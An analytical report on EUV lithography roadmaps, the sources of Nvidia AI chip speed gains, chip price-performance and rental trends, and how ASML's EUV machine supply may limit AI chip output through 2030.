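TSMC said in 2022 that it would bring in High-NA machines for development in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2022). In April 2025 it ruled them out for A14, its 2028 node, and said the number of processing steps would stay similar without them (van Gerven, 2025, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). A year later it also ruled them out for its 2029 nodes. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters that getting more out of existing machines was "definitely a strength", according to The Standard's *TSMC shows smaller faster chips without a pricey new tool from ASML*. TSMC did not commit to volume production with High-NA until September 2026, when it said production would start in 2030.

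Standard EUV machines can already print lines much closer together than chipmakers can place gates. If density followed resolution, High-NA's move from 13 nm to 8 nm lines would raise density by (13/8)², or 2.6 times, but no chipmaker has announced such a jump. TSMC expects A14 to be 1.23 times as dense as N2 using standard machines, and Intel can offer the same 14A designs with or without High-NA.

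TSMC's later commitment to High-NA is consistent with this. According to imec, a layer with wires at a pitch of 20 nm or less needs three or four standard masks, at which point High-NA becomes cheaper. Tom's Hardware, in *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, expects the company to begin with A10 or A11, the successors to its 2029 nodes. Forecasters should therefore treat High-NA as a way to keep slow improvement affordable, and should not assume a jump in density in the year it arrives.

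### An NA of 0.75, and thinner wires

ASML is also studying machines with an NA of 0.75, which it calls Hyper-NA. At the same k₁, they would print 5.9 nm lines. In *The Future Of EUV* (Malik), ASML's Jos Benschop says the industry will probably need another increase in NA by the second half of the 2030s. Tom's Hardware quotes an estimate that the machines might cost about $720 million each.

Further shrinking gets harder in three ways. Depth of focus roughly halves again. Light arriving at very steep angles forms a clear image only if it has the right polarisation, and the filters that select it absorb light. Electrons released in the resist also blur the pattern by about 2 nm, a third of the line's width, however good the optics are.

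Limiting random defects would also require more light. A square 6 nm wide has about a fifth of the area of one 13 nm wide, so it needs nearly five times the dose to receive the same number of photons. The 1,000 W source that ASML plans is only four times as powerful as the 250 W sources of 2018. Better contrast and resists would have to make up the difference, or the machine would have to run more slowly.

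Wires may stop benefiting from finer printing before the printing fails. Copper wires need a lining that keeps the metal out of the surrounding insulation. If the lining is 2 nm thick on each side, a 9 nm wire has only 5 nm of copper, and electrons collide more often with its walls, which raises its resistance further. For its 18 nm pitch, imec used ruthenium, which can work with little or no lining. A 9 nm wire is about 45 silicon atoms across, but a 2 nm lining is only about ten, so atomic size will limit thin films long before it limits wires.

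### Stacking transistors

A logic cell contains two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other. If stacking halved the area of every cell, it would double logic density without finer printing, equal to roughly eight to ten years of progress at the pace TSMC currently plans. The real gain would be smaller, because the lower transistor still needs contacts and the wires above the cell still need space. Chipmakers also could not repeat the gain cheaply, because each further level would add manufacturing steps and heat.

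Intel, Samsung and TSMC presented working laboratory CFETs in December 2023, but none has put them in a product. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to adopt them some time after its first High-NA node. Patel and colleagues argue that stacking transistors will slow the shrinking of lines in the 2030s, and that High-NA will become cheaper to use as resists and light sources improve. Their forecast is plausible, but it concerns processes that do not yet exist.

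### Other ways to print

In a free-electron laser, an accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets that makes them emit light. Research facilities have produced EUV light this way for years. One laser might supply several scanners without spraying tin on their mirrors. The American start-up xLight is developing one for chip factories, and Bits&Chips reported in August 2026 that Elon Musk had hinted at using the technology in his planned Terafab chip plant. At a wavelength of 13.5 nm, a free-electron laser would make exposures faster or cheaper but not print finer lines.

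X-ray lithography could print finer lines, and the start-up Substrate announced in October 2025 that it had matched the resolution of High-NA with X-rays from an accelerator. But resolution was never the main weakness of X-rays, and IBM's X-ray programme lost to optical lithography despite printing fine lines. A new entrant has to show that it can align dozens of layers at factory speed with very few defects, which it cannot do with sample images.

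Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist like a stamp, so the wavelength of light does not limit its resolution. Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine since 2023 and advertises 14 nm lines. That makes nanoimprint the most commercially advanced of these methods, but contact between template and wafer can cause defects, and a damaged template repeats its flaws on every chip. The leading logic chipmakers' announced production plans all depend on EUV.

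### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, former ASML engineers helped build the prototype, which was completed early that year and fills nearly an entire factory floor. TrendForce (2025) adds that the builders used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype generates EUV light. It had made no working chips by August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

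A separate Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed a light source in October 2026 without switching it on. The company reports an output of 15 W. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* assumes this is the power at the plasma. If 22 percent of that reached the scanner, as with ASML's 2018 source, the scanner would receive about 3 W, compared with 250 W from ASML's source. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to bring its technology to market.

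ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes in 2006 to volume production by its customers. The same pace starting from 2025 would put Chinese volume production in 2038. China should move faster because it knows which approach works and employs people who have done it before. If it took half as long, production would start in 2031 or 2032. But ASML could buy the best mirrors, lasers and other components from suppliers around the world, while China has to replace many of them under export controls.

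Huawei is also trying to raise density without waiting for EUV. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a circuit design method called Logic Folding, which Huawei already uses in one phone processor to shorten signal paths and pack transistors more tightly. The company expects to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It has not said how many transistors per square millimetre that means, so outsiders have little to check the goal against.

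## How much of AI chip progress comes from smaller transistors

Between 2020 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose about sevenfold, or nearly three doublings, for calculations with 16-bit numbers. About one doubling came from packing transistors more densely, one from using twice as much silicon, and one from getting more calculation out of each transistor. Developers who could also switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gained another factor of four. Better manufacturing contributed more than the increase in density, because each new process also cuts the energy per operation, and heat limits how fast a large chip can run.

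### What peak speed depends on

Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. A GPU's peak speed is the product of four factors:

operations per second = silicon area × transistors per unit of area × operations per transistor per clock cycle × clock frequency.

A single die has to fit within the scanner's 858 mm² exposure field. Nvidia's largest dies have been within about 5 percent of that size since 2017, so the company can add much more area only by joining several dies in one package.

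Operations per transistor rose mainly because of matrix units, circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work in an AI model. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe Nvidia's first version, from 2017, which multiplies two 4×4 matrices in each clock cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications, so the unit performs 64 multiplications on 32 input numbers. A processor that fetched two numbers for every multiplication would fetch 128. For n×n matrices, the unit does n/2 multiplications per number fetched, so larger units spend a smaller share of their transistors and energy on moving data.

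Shorter numbers help too. They need smaller multipliers and take up less memory, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

Power also limits a chip's speed, because operations per second equal watts times operations per joule. A chip with more transistors than its cooling can handle has to run them more slowly or leave some idle.

### From the A100 to the H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia made the A100 on TSMC's N7 process and the H100 on 4N, a customised version of N5. It made the next generation, Blackwell, on 4NP. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) describes 4NP as a higher-performing version of 4N and notes that Nvidia was doing without a major new node "for the first time in ages". The two steps are therefore useful to compare, because only the first used a major new node.

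| | A100 | H100 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Silicon area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | about 1,630 mm² |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed | 624 | 1,980 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | none | none | 9,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2 | 3.35 | 8 |
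| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

The transistor counts and areas match those that two Nvidia engineers, Tirumala and Wong (2024), gave in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*. They put Blackwell's area only at more than 1,600 mm², so the table assumes that each of its two dies is as large as the H100's. Dividing these figures gives the contribution of each factor:

| Factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | A100 to B200 |
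|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Silicon area | 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 16-bit operations per second per transistor | 2.15 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| 16-bit speed | 3.17 | 2.27 | 7.21 |

The density gain from the A100 to the H100 closely matches the measured 1.52-fold gain from N7 to N5. The rest of the H100's performance gain over the A100 came from more computation per transistor. The H100's matrix units reach their rated speed at a clock of about 1.83 GHz, compared with 1.41 GHz in the A100, which accounts for a factor of 1.3. Larger matrix units and other design changes account for the remaining factor of 1.65.

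Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 2.27 times the 16-bit speed, so each transistor does 13 percent less 16-bit work per second. Some of the extra transistors probably went into the link between the dies, the wider memory connections and the circuits for 4-bit numbers. Transistor density rose 30 percent with hardly any change in the manufacturing process, probably because Nvidia used denser layouts or a different mix of circuits. Density can therefore rise without a new process node, though there is a limit to how much a designer can tighten the same layout.

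Clock speed contributed little to Blackwell's gain over the H100. According to Tirumala and Wong, each of Blackwell's clusters of processors does twice as many 16-bit operations per cycle as one of the H100's. More clusters and a faster clock together account for the remaining factor of 1.14.

Part of Blackwell's speed also came from using more electricity. The B200 draws 43 percent more power than the H100 and does 59 percent more 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia announced a slower Blackwell chip, the B100, which is rated at 700 W like the H100, and Smith estimates that it is roughly 80 percent faster than the H100. The B100 has 78 percent of the B200's speed at 70 percent of its power, so it uses about 10 percent less energy per operation than the B200. The formula for switching power predicts this, since a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage. Extra silicon can therefore save energy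 even when the transistors do not improve.

Density also excludes much of the N5 family's benefit to the H100, because the process reduced power use too. TSMC's stated power saving of 30 percent from N7 to N5 would allow 1.43 times as many operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.81 times as many operations per joule as the A100, so the new process may account for more than half of that improvement, measured in doublings. Blackwell got no comparable efficiency gain from its process.

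### The twentyfold headline

Nvidia advertises Blackwell at 20 quadrillion operations per second, about 20 times the H100's 16-bit speed. Most of that multiple comes from a change in what counts as an operation:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| B200 compared with H100, both at 16 bits | 2.27 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Fastest version of the chip instead of the B200 | 1.11 |
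| Total | 20.2 |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The chip can do this only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, so the extra speed depends on the model.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Blackwell makes up for some of the lost precision by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. Tirumala and Wong report that an Nvidia language model with 340 billion parameters got the same score on a general knowledge test, 81.1, with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. This is good evidence that 4-bit numbers can work for running a finished model, but it comes from one test, reported by Nvidia, which sells the chip. Training is harder at such low precision, and Smith reported in 2024 that Nvidia was aiming for 8 bits for training.

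At launch, Nvidia also projected that Blackwell systems would run one very large model 30 times faster per chip than the H100. In this comparison, the systems had to respond quickly, and Blackwell used 4-bit numbers. Fast connections linked up to 72 Blackwell chips, while the H100 servers had eight chips each and communicated over a slower network. When a model is too large for one server, better links between chips can matter more than the chips' own speed.

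### The long-run trends

To measure the longer trend, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted each property Y to an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year. Annual growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.48, so speed grew 62 percent a year and doubled every 1.43 years.

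In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found growth of only 36 percent a year in the same quantity. That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and covers hardware from several makers. In 2026, Epoch AI also measured the price-performance of the chips that customers bought.

| Source | Chips | Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
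|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| | | 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| | | Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| | | Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| | | Rated power | 5% | 15 years |
| | | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Rahman | Machine-learning hardware from several makers | 16-bit speed | 36% | 2.3 years |
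| Epoch AI | AI chips sold 2023–2025 | Speed per dollar, adjusted for number format | 49% | 1.7 years |

Some forecasts still use a 2022 estimate by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year. They based it on the 32-bit speed of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The estimate reasonably described GPUs in general, but it left out the matrix units and number formats shorter than 32 bits that modern AI work mostly uses. Our World in Data also uses 32-bit speed in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), and warns that AI training may run faster than its chart suggests.

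### Why the estimates differ

Number format explains much of the disagreement, because the estimates are close at 32 bits and differ more at 16. For 32-bit speed per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 31 percent a year and cite 30 percent from Epoch AI's earlier work, compared with the 33 percent estimated in 2022.

The choice of chips also matters. Epoch AI's earlier studies covered about 170 devices and treated matrix units separately from ordinary processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used hardware too much weight. They put both kinds of unit on one curve because the two share the limited space on a chip. Their method is better for describing what buyers of Nvidia chips gained but less suitable for forecasting, because matrix units can be introduced only once.

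The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest chips grew 69 percent a year, or about 12,000-fold over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute roughly a factor of ten to the arrival of 16-bit hardware and matrix units. Without that factor of ten, growth would have been roughly 48 percent a year. A forecaster who expects no similar invention should start closer to 48 percent than to 69 percent.

"Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, is much further from the other estimates. One version claims a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year, by comparing 16-bit operations in 2016 with 4-bit operations and sparsity in 2024. The lower precision and sparsity account for a factor of eight. The remaining gain is still about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year, but it covers only a few selected chips.

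Epoch AI's 2026 estimate divides the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, so each chip is weighted by its share of spending. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the speed doesn't count as progress. The central estimate is that performance per dollar grows 45 percent a year before correcting for inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. That is close to the 41 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found with very different methods.

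Growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Blackwell, which made up 79 percent of spending by the end of 2025. The series contains essentially one change of chip generation, and its first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40 percent a year instead of 49, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty in projecting the trend forward. But a longer comparison supports a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, or a doubling about every 1.7 years.

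Even this measure doesn't fully remove the effect of number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, the latest Blackwell chip in their data, is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than the usual twice as fast. Multiplying by bits therefore still leaves a gain of more than 50 percent from switching to 4-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the older GB200, but probably only for 4-bit work.

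### Memory and energy

A chip can reach its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. Memory bandwidth has grown 23 percent a year while 16-bit speed has grown 62 percent, so a chip has to do more calculations with each number it fetches to keep its processors busy. From the A100 to the H100, the number of 16-bit operations per byte of bandwidth rose from 156 to 296. Blackwell lowered it to 281 by using 1.6 times as many data lines to memory, each about 1.5 times as fast. Both changes depend more on memory chips and packaging than on smaller transistors in the processor.

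Bandwidth matters most when a model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance, or how well chips run finished models, that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure growth across all the chips in use, not progress per chip, but they show that peak speed can understate recent gains as well as overstate them.

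Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that energy efficiency doubled every two years. The 2026 overview in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about the same rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues report an improvement of 55 percent a year for the fastest Nvidia chips at 16 bits, which again includes the effect of the arrival of matrix units.

The B200 fell short of both trends. At 16 bits, it performs 59 percent more operations per joule than the H100, which was announced two years earlier. That is a gain of 26 percent a year, compared with 35 percent from the A100 to the H100. Two steps are too few to establish a pattern, but if manufacturing matters for energy efficiency, we would expect a slower gain in the generation without a new node. Users who could move from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the B200 got about 3.2 times as many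 operations per joule.

### Which gains can run out

The numbers that AI chips compute with can't be shorter than one bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible. A 2-bit number can take only four values and a 1-bit number only two, so models that use such short numbers may not work well enough to be widely adopted. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the numbers can keep getting shorter.

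Specialisation also has a limit. Nvidia has made room for AI work partly by giving less space to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. The B200 is 40 percent slower than the H100 at 64-bit matrix calculations despite having twice the silicon, and AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits. Nvidia can reassign that space only once, and a chip that already consists mostly of matrix units has little left to convert. Designers can still improve the matrix units themselves.

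Silicon area can keep growing for a while, since a package can hold more than two dies. But this is expansion more than technical progress, because a chip with twice the silicon uses twice as much of a wafer and, without other savings, needs about twice the power. Packages also have limits, because every die needs cooling, power and fast connections to memory and the other dies.

Higher power per chip helps only customers who have electricity to spare. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply has to run 30 percent fewer chips if each draws 1,000 W instead of 700 W. The data centre's total speed can rise only as fast as its chips' operations per joule.

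Density and energy per operation still depend on better manufacturing, which is likely to bring only modest gains. TSMC's plans imply that logic density will double about every eight years. Its stated power savings from N5 through N3E and N2 to A14 would cut energy per operation to about 37 percent of its 2020 level by 2028, which means efficiency would improve by around 13 percent a year. Counted in doublings, that is a little over a third of the 40 percent trend, and the rest relies on design and number formats. If designers found no further savings, which is unlikely, efficiency would double only every five to six years.

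Better chips also account for only part of the fall in the cost of AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about threefold a year.

### Price is not cost

Price-performance depends on what sellers charge as well as on how well the chips perform. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, although its specifications stayed the same. The prices listed for Nvidia's chips also include Nvidia's profit, while those for Google's and Amazon's chips are close to what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This helps explain why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300.

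IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'* puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75 percent in the quarter ended July 2026, so its prices were on average about four times its direct costs. In its 2023 financial year the margin was 56.9 percent. If the margin returned to that level while costs stayed the same, prices would fall by 42 percent and performance per dollar would rise by 72 percent. That gain equals about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's rate and would require no improvement in the chips.

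Rental prices in 2026 show the opposite effect. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, and until late 2025 they did. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a range of $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for an H100 in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour that October to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar of rent bought 28 percent less calculation from the same chip. The firm attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and media generation, and to expensive memory, which raised server prices and delayed new capacity.

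Rents kept rising for much of the year. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, an H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October.

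Rents showed signs of easing by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10 percent in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for small blocks of chips but still rising for large ones with fast networks. The investor Ken Griffin has warned that rents could collapse if supply overtakes demand, as prices for telecommunications capacity did after the fibre-optic boom around 2000. A forecast based on rents would have shown progress going backwards in 2026 and might show a sudden leap after a glut, even though the chips improved at their usual pace.

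## EUV machine supply as a limit on AI chip output

AI developers can get more compute from better chips or from more chips, and EUV affects both. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so its output limits how many advanced chips the world can make. One estimate of that limit is about 200 gigawatts (GW) of new AI chips a year by 2030, measured by the power that data centres full of them would draw. Other defensible inputs give estimates from about 90 to 400 GW. Until at least 2027, shortages of memory and factory space are likely to limit output as much as the supply of EUV machines.

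### From wafers to gigawatts

The estimate comes from Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, reasoned as follows:

1. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM memory.
2. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 mask layers, and EUV machines print about 20 of them. That makes 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes.
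3. The 5 nm chips and the memory bring the total to about 2 million passes.
4. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes a year. One gigawatt therefore occupies 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.
5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700.
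6. If all 700 worked only for AI, they could supply 700 / 3.5 = 200 GW of new chips each year.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that.

The wafer count is plausible but probably a little high. A B200 is rated at 1,000 W, so a gigawatt could power at most a million of them, containing about 1.63 billion square millimetres of silicon. If 46 percent of each wafer ends up in working chips, as Bajarin's cost model implied for N5, a million B200s would take about 50,000 wafers. Cooling and networking also use electricity, so the real number of processors is lower. But Nvidia is also moving its CPUs and network chips to 3 nm, and Patel's total may include them.

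Memory accounts for about 40 percent of the passes. With 15 EUV layers on each 5 nm wafer, the 5 nm chips need 90,000 passes, which leaves about 810,000 for memory, or nearly five per DRAM wafer. ASML (2025) reported that memory makers were adding EUV layers to their latest and future processes. If each DRAM wafer needed eight passes, a gigawatt would take 2.55 million passes in total, 27 percent more than Patel assumed.

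### How fast the machines run

The speed of 75 wafers an hour is far below the 230 at which ASML rates its current standard machine, the NXE:3800E. But ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page gives that rating for a dose of 30 mJ/cm², and higher doses slow the machines down. Many machines in use are also older and slower.

Factory records support Patel's figure better than the machines' ratings do. In the ASML presentation *EUV Industrialization*, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) reported that customers had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022. Customers had received 127 machines by the end of 2021 and 181 by the end of 2022. Dividing the 52 million exposures in 2022 by the average number of machines and the hours in the year gives about 39 wafers an hour per machine, including downtime. Patel assumes 67.5, also allowing for downtime.

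*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) found a similarly low average for late 2022 and considered several explanations, including idle machines, high doses and wafers run for research. The data cannot distinguish among these explanations. New machines also lower the average, because ASML ships them in pieces and customers need months to reassemble and test them.

The machines in use in 2022 were rated at 112 to 160 wafers an hour, depending on the model, so they averaged between 24 and 35 percent of their rated speed. At the same percentages, machines rated at 230 wafers an hour would average 56 to 80. Patel's figure of 67.5 is close to the middle of that range.

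Chipmakers can expose many more wafers per EUV machine than the 2022 average when they need to. In 2022, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers, or at least 57 an hour averaged over the year. The best machine averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week, or 121 an hour, about three-quarters of its rated speed. If demand for AI chips keeps factories full, the average should rise well above its 2022 level.

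### Price and the difficulty of expanding

Patel quotes a price of $300 million to $400 million per machine, but he is partly looking ahead to 2028. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines, an average of $270 million each. An earlier Tom's Hardware article put the price of the NXE:3800E at roughly $180 million. Prices are likely to rise, since ASML has agreed to new terms with its main customers that will take full effect from 2028.

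Customers could afford to pay more for EUV machines, though the price does not change the number a gigawatt needs. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $950 million at $270 million each, while Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $50 billion. The machines also keep working for years after they have made the chips for the first gigawatt.

However, more money cannot quickly produce more machines. Each one needs a light source from San Diego, a mask stage from Connecticut, and a wafer stage and optics from Europe. ASML reported 5,100 suppliers in its *Strategic report* for 2025, and some parts depend on small groups of specialists who take years to train. Patel also argues that companies further down the supply chain are less convinced that AI demand will last, so each plans for somewhat less than its customers want. If four companies in a row each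 built 10 percent less than its customer asked for, the last would build only 66 percent of the original amount.

### ASML's output and plans

ASML has already raised its plans beyond what Patel expected. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 of them standard. ASML (2026) announced in July that it would have capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and that it was studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028.

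| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study |

Patel had expected ASML to reach a little over 100 only by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even these increases would not meet demand (*Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company is looking for ways to build more machines in 2028 and beyond.

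ASML's order backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, and Tom's Hardware put EUV's share at 65 percent, or about €25 billion. At the average price in the third quarter of 2026, that would buy roughly 100 EUV machines, more than two years of output at the 2025 rate. According to ASML (2026), by July 2026 customers had placed nearly all the orders the company needed for 2027 and many for 2028. Some have since asked about machines for 2029 and 2030.

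ASML's past plans give some reason for caution. In 2023, Maas and colleagues expected the company to ship 90 standard machines a year by 2025 or 2026, about twice as many as it shipped in 2025. The shortfall does not show that ASML could not build that many. In 2025, the company expected customers to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, because each new machine was faster.

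The rated speed of ASML's EUV machines rose from 160 wafers an hour on the previous model to 230 on the current one. A model rated at 260 will arrive in small quantities in 2027, and ASML (2026) expects to reach 330 in 2031 with its 1,000 W light source. If ASML ships 110 machines rated at 260 in 2028, it will add 2.8 times as much rated capacity as it did with 44 machines rated at 230.

Upgrades add capacity sooner. ASML called them the easiest and fastest way for customers to increase output, and many consist mainly of software, so installing them takes little machine time. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was €400 million above its forecast, mainly because of upgrades. Patel left faster machines out of his calculation for simplicity, so his limit for 2030 could be too low even if ASML builds only as many machines as he expected.

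### The limit with other inputs

The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of inputs. All three columns start from about 275 machines at the beginning of 2026.

| | Slow case | Patel | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers an hour, after downtime | 39 | 67.5 | 121 |
| EUV passes per gigawatt | 2.55 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Machines per gigawatt | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Machines by the end of 2030 | 680 | 700 | 755 |
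| Annual limit if all served AI | 91 GW | 200 GW | 400 GW |
| Annual limit if half served AI | 46 GW | 100 GW | 200 GW |

In the slow case, EUV machines work no faster than in 2022, each DRAM wafer needs eight EUV passes, and ASML's output stays at 85 machines a year after 2027. In the fast case, every machine runs all year at the rate of the best week of 2022, and ASML builds 110 machines a year from 2028.

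Machine speed matters much more than the number of machines. The slow case is too pessimistic about speed, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be faster than any in use in 2022. The fast case assumes that a whole fleet can match one machine's best week, although that rate, 121 wafers an hour, is only about half the current rating. Patel's 200 GW is a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

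The figures in all three columns also include a full year of output from machines delivered in late 2030. Using the average number of machines in place during the year would lower Patel's limit to about 186 GW. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers will also still need some of the capacity. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give wafers to CPU makers because it expects their demand to grow more steadily than demand for AI chips.

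A limit in gigawatts allows more computation as chips become more energy efficient. If efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year, a gigawatt of chips made in 2030 would do nearly four times as many operations per second as a gigawatt of chips made in 2026.

### AI's share of wafers, packaging and memory

In 2025 AI used only a small part of the world's most advanced logic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used these shares of the world's supply:

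| Component | Share used in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Advanced logic, at 3 to 5 nm | about 12% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% |

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, and advanced packaging, which connects the HBM closely to the processor. Most phone and PC processors need neither.

Epoch AI used revenue and prices to estimate how many chips each company sold. It then worked out how many wafers and how much memory those chips needed, allowing for inventories and for the months between making a die and shipping a finished chip. To estimate the total supply of logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price and adjusted for TSMC's market share, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

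These figures are estimates, and the 12 percent excludes other AI chip designers, such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that the remaining share includes idle capacity and errors in the model as well as other companies' chips. But the gap between 12 and 90 percent is too large for such errors to explain. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025.

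The wafer count also helps to check the machine speed Patel assumed. At 15 to 20 EUV passes each, 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers need about 50 to 70 million passes. Around 250 machines running at Patel's speed could complete 148 million a year. Memory, 7 nm chips and research account for some of the difference, but machines in 2025 may well have been slower than he assumed or idle part of the time.

While AI companies use only a small share of advanced wafers, they can get more by outbidding other customers, but their share cannot rise indefinitely. Suppose the total supply of advanced wafers grows 30 percent a year, and AI's share rises from 12 to 60 percent over four years. The number of wafers for AI then grows 94 percent a year. If the share stops rising, growth falls to 30 percent, even though the factories are expanding as fast as before. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first four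 years would be treating the rise in AI's share as growth in manufacturing.

Patel believes the industry has already used up this gain. Phones and PCs once took most of its capacity, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Patel's claim seems too strong for logic wafers, given Epoch AI's figure of 12 percent, although the share is probably rising quickly. Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm capacity, and Nvidia will take more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in the interview.

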